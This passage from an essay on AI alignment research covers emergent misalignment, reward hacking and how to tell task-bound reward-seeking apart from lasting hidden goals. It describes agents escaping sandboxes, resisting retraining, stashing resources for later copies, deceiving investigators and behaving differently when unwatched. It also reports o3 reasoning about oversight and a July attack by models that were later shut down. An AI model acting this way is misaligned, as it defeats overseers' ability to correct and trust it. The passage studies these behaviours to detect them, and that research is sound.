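A model's character can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) studied models that were trained on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, and then behaved badly in many others. The company traced this to a feature inside the network associated with a misaligned persona. Some of the experiments on learned cheating suggest that rewarding cheating has a similar effect. If so, a flawed training environment may undo a good character. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this, but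 it can only cover the kinds of cheating that developers think to mention.

### Observations that would favour each side

If agents' goals end with the task, agents should stop when they have finished, even with time and access left over. Their misbehaviour should also mostly disappear when developers give them an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, so it should be possible to test this. If agents trained this way still look for ways out of their sandboxes, trying to finish the task won't be enough to explain their behaviour.

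Evidence for lasting goals would include an agent giving up an easy reward to avoid retraining, leaving money, passwords or computing power for later copies when this doesn't help its own task, or deceiving human investigators after its score is final. Repetition would make the evidence much stronger. One agent that leaves a file behind might be careless, but if agents on unrelated tasks all protected the same thing, their behavior would be hard to explain as separate attempts to score well.

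A model would show a decent character by refusing to cheat when cheating would earn a reward, and by continuing to refuse late in training, under pressure from other agents, and when it believes nobody is watching.

A model with good character and a model with a hidden lasting aim can behave alike. In an honest test, a decent model might turn down the offer of maximum reward because taking it would be wrong, while an influence-seeker would turn it down to avoid being caught. So the test can identify some short-term reward-seekers, but a model that passes could be very safe or very dangerous.

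Researchers can learn more by following a model through training, starting before it is capable enough to hide its motives. The experiments on o3 did this for reward-seeking. OpenAI has also found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their work would be graded or overseen as reinforcement learning went on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate what motives were behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Such an investigation may still be possible for the July attack. OpenAI has shut down the models that drove it, but says it moved the saved versions into restricted storage.
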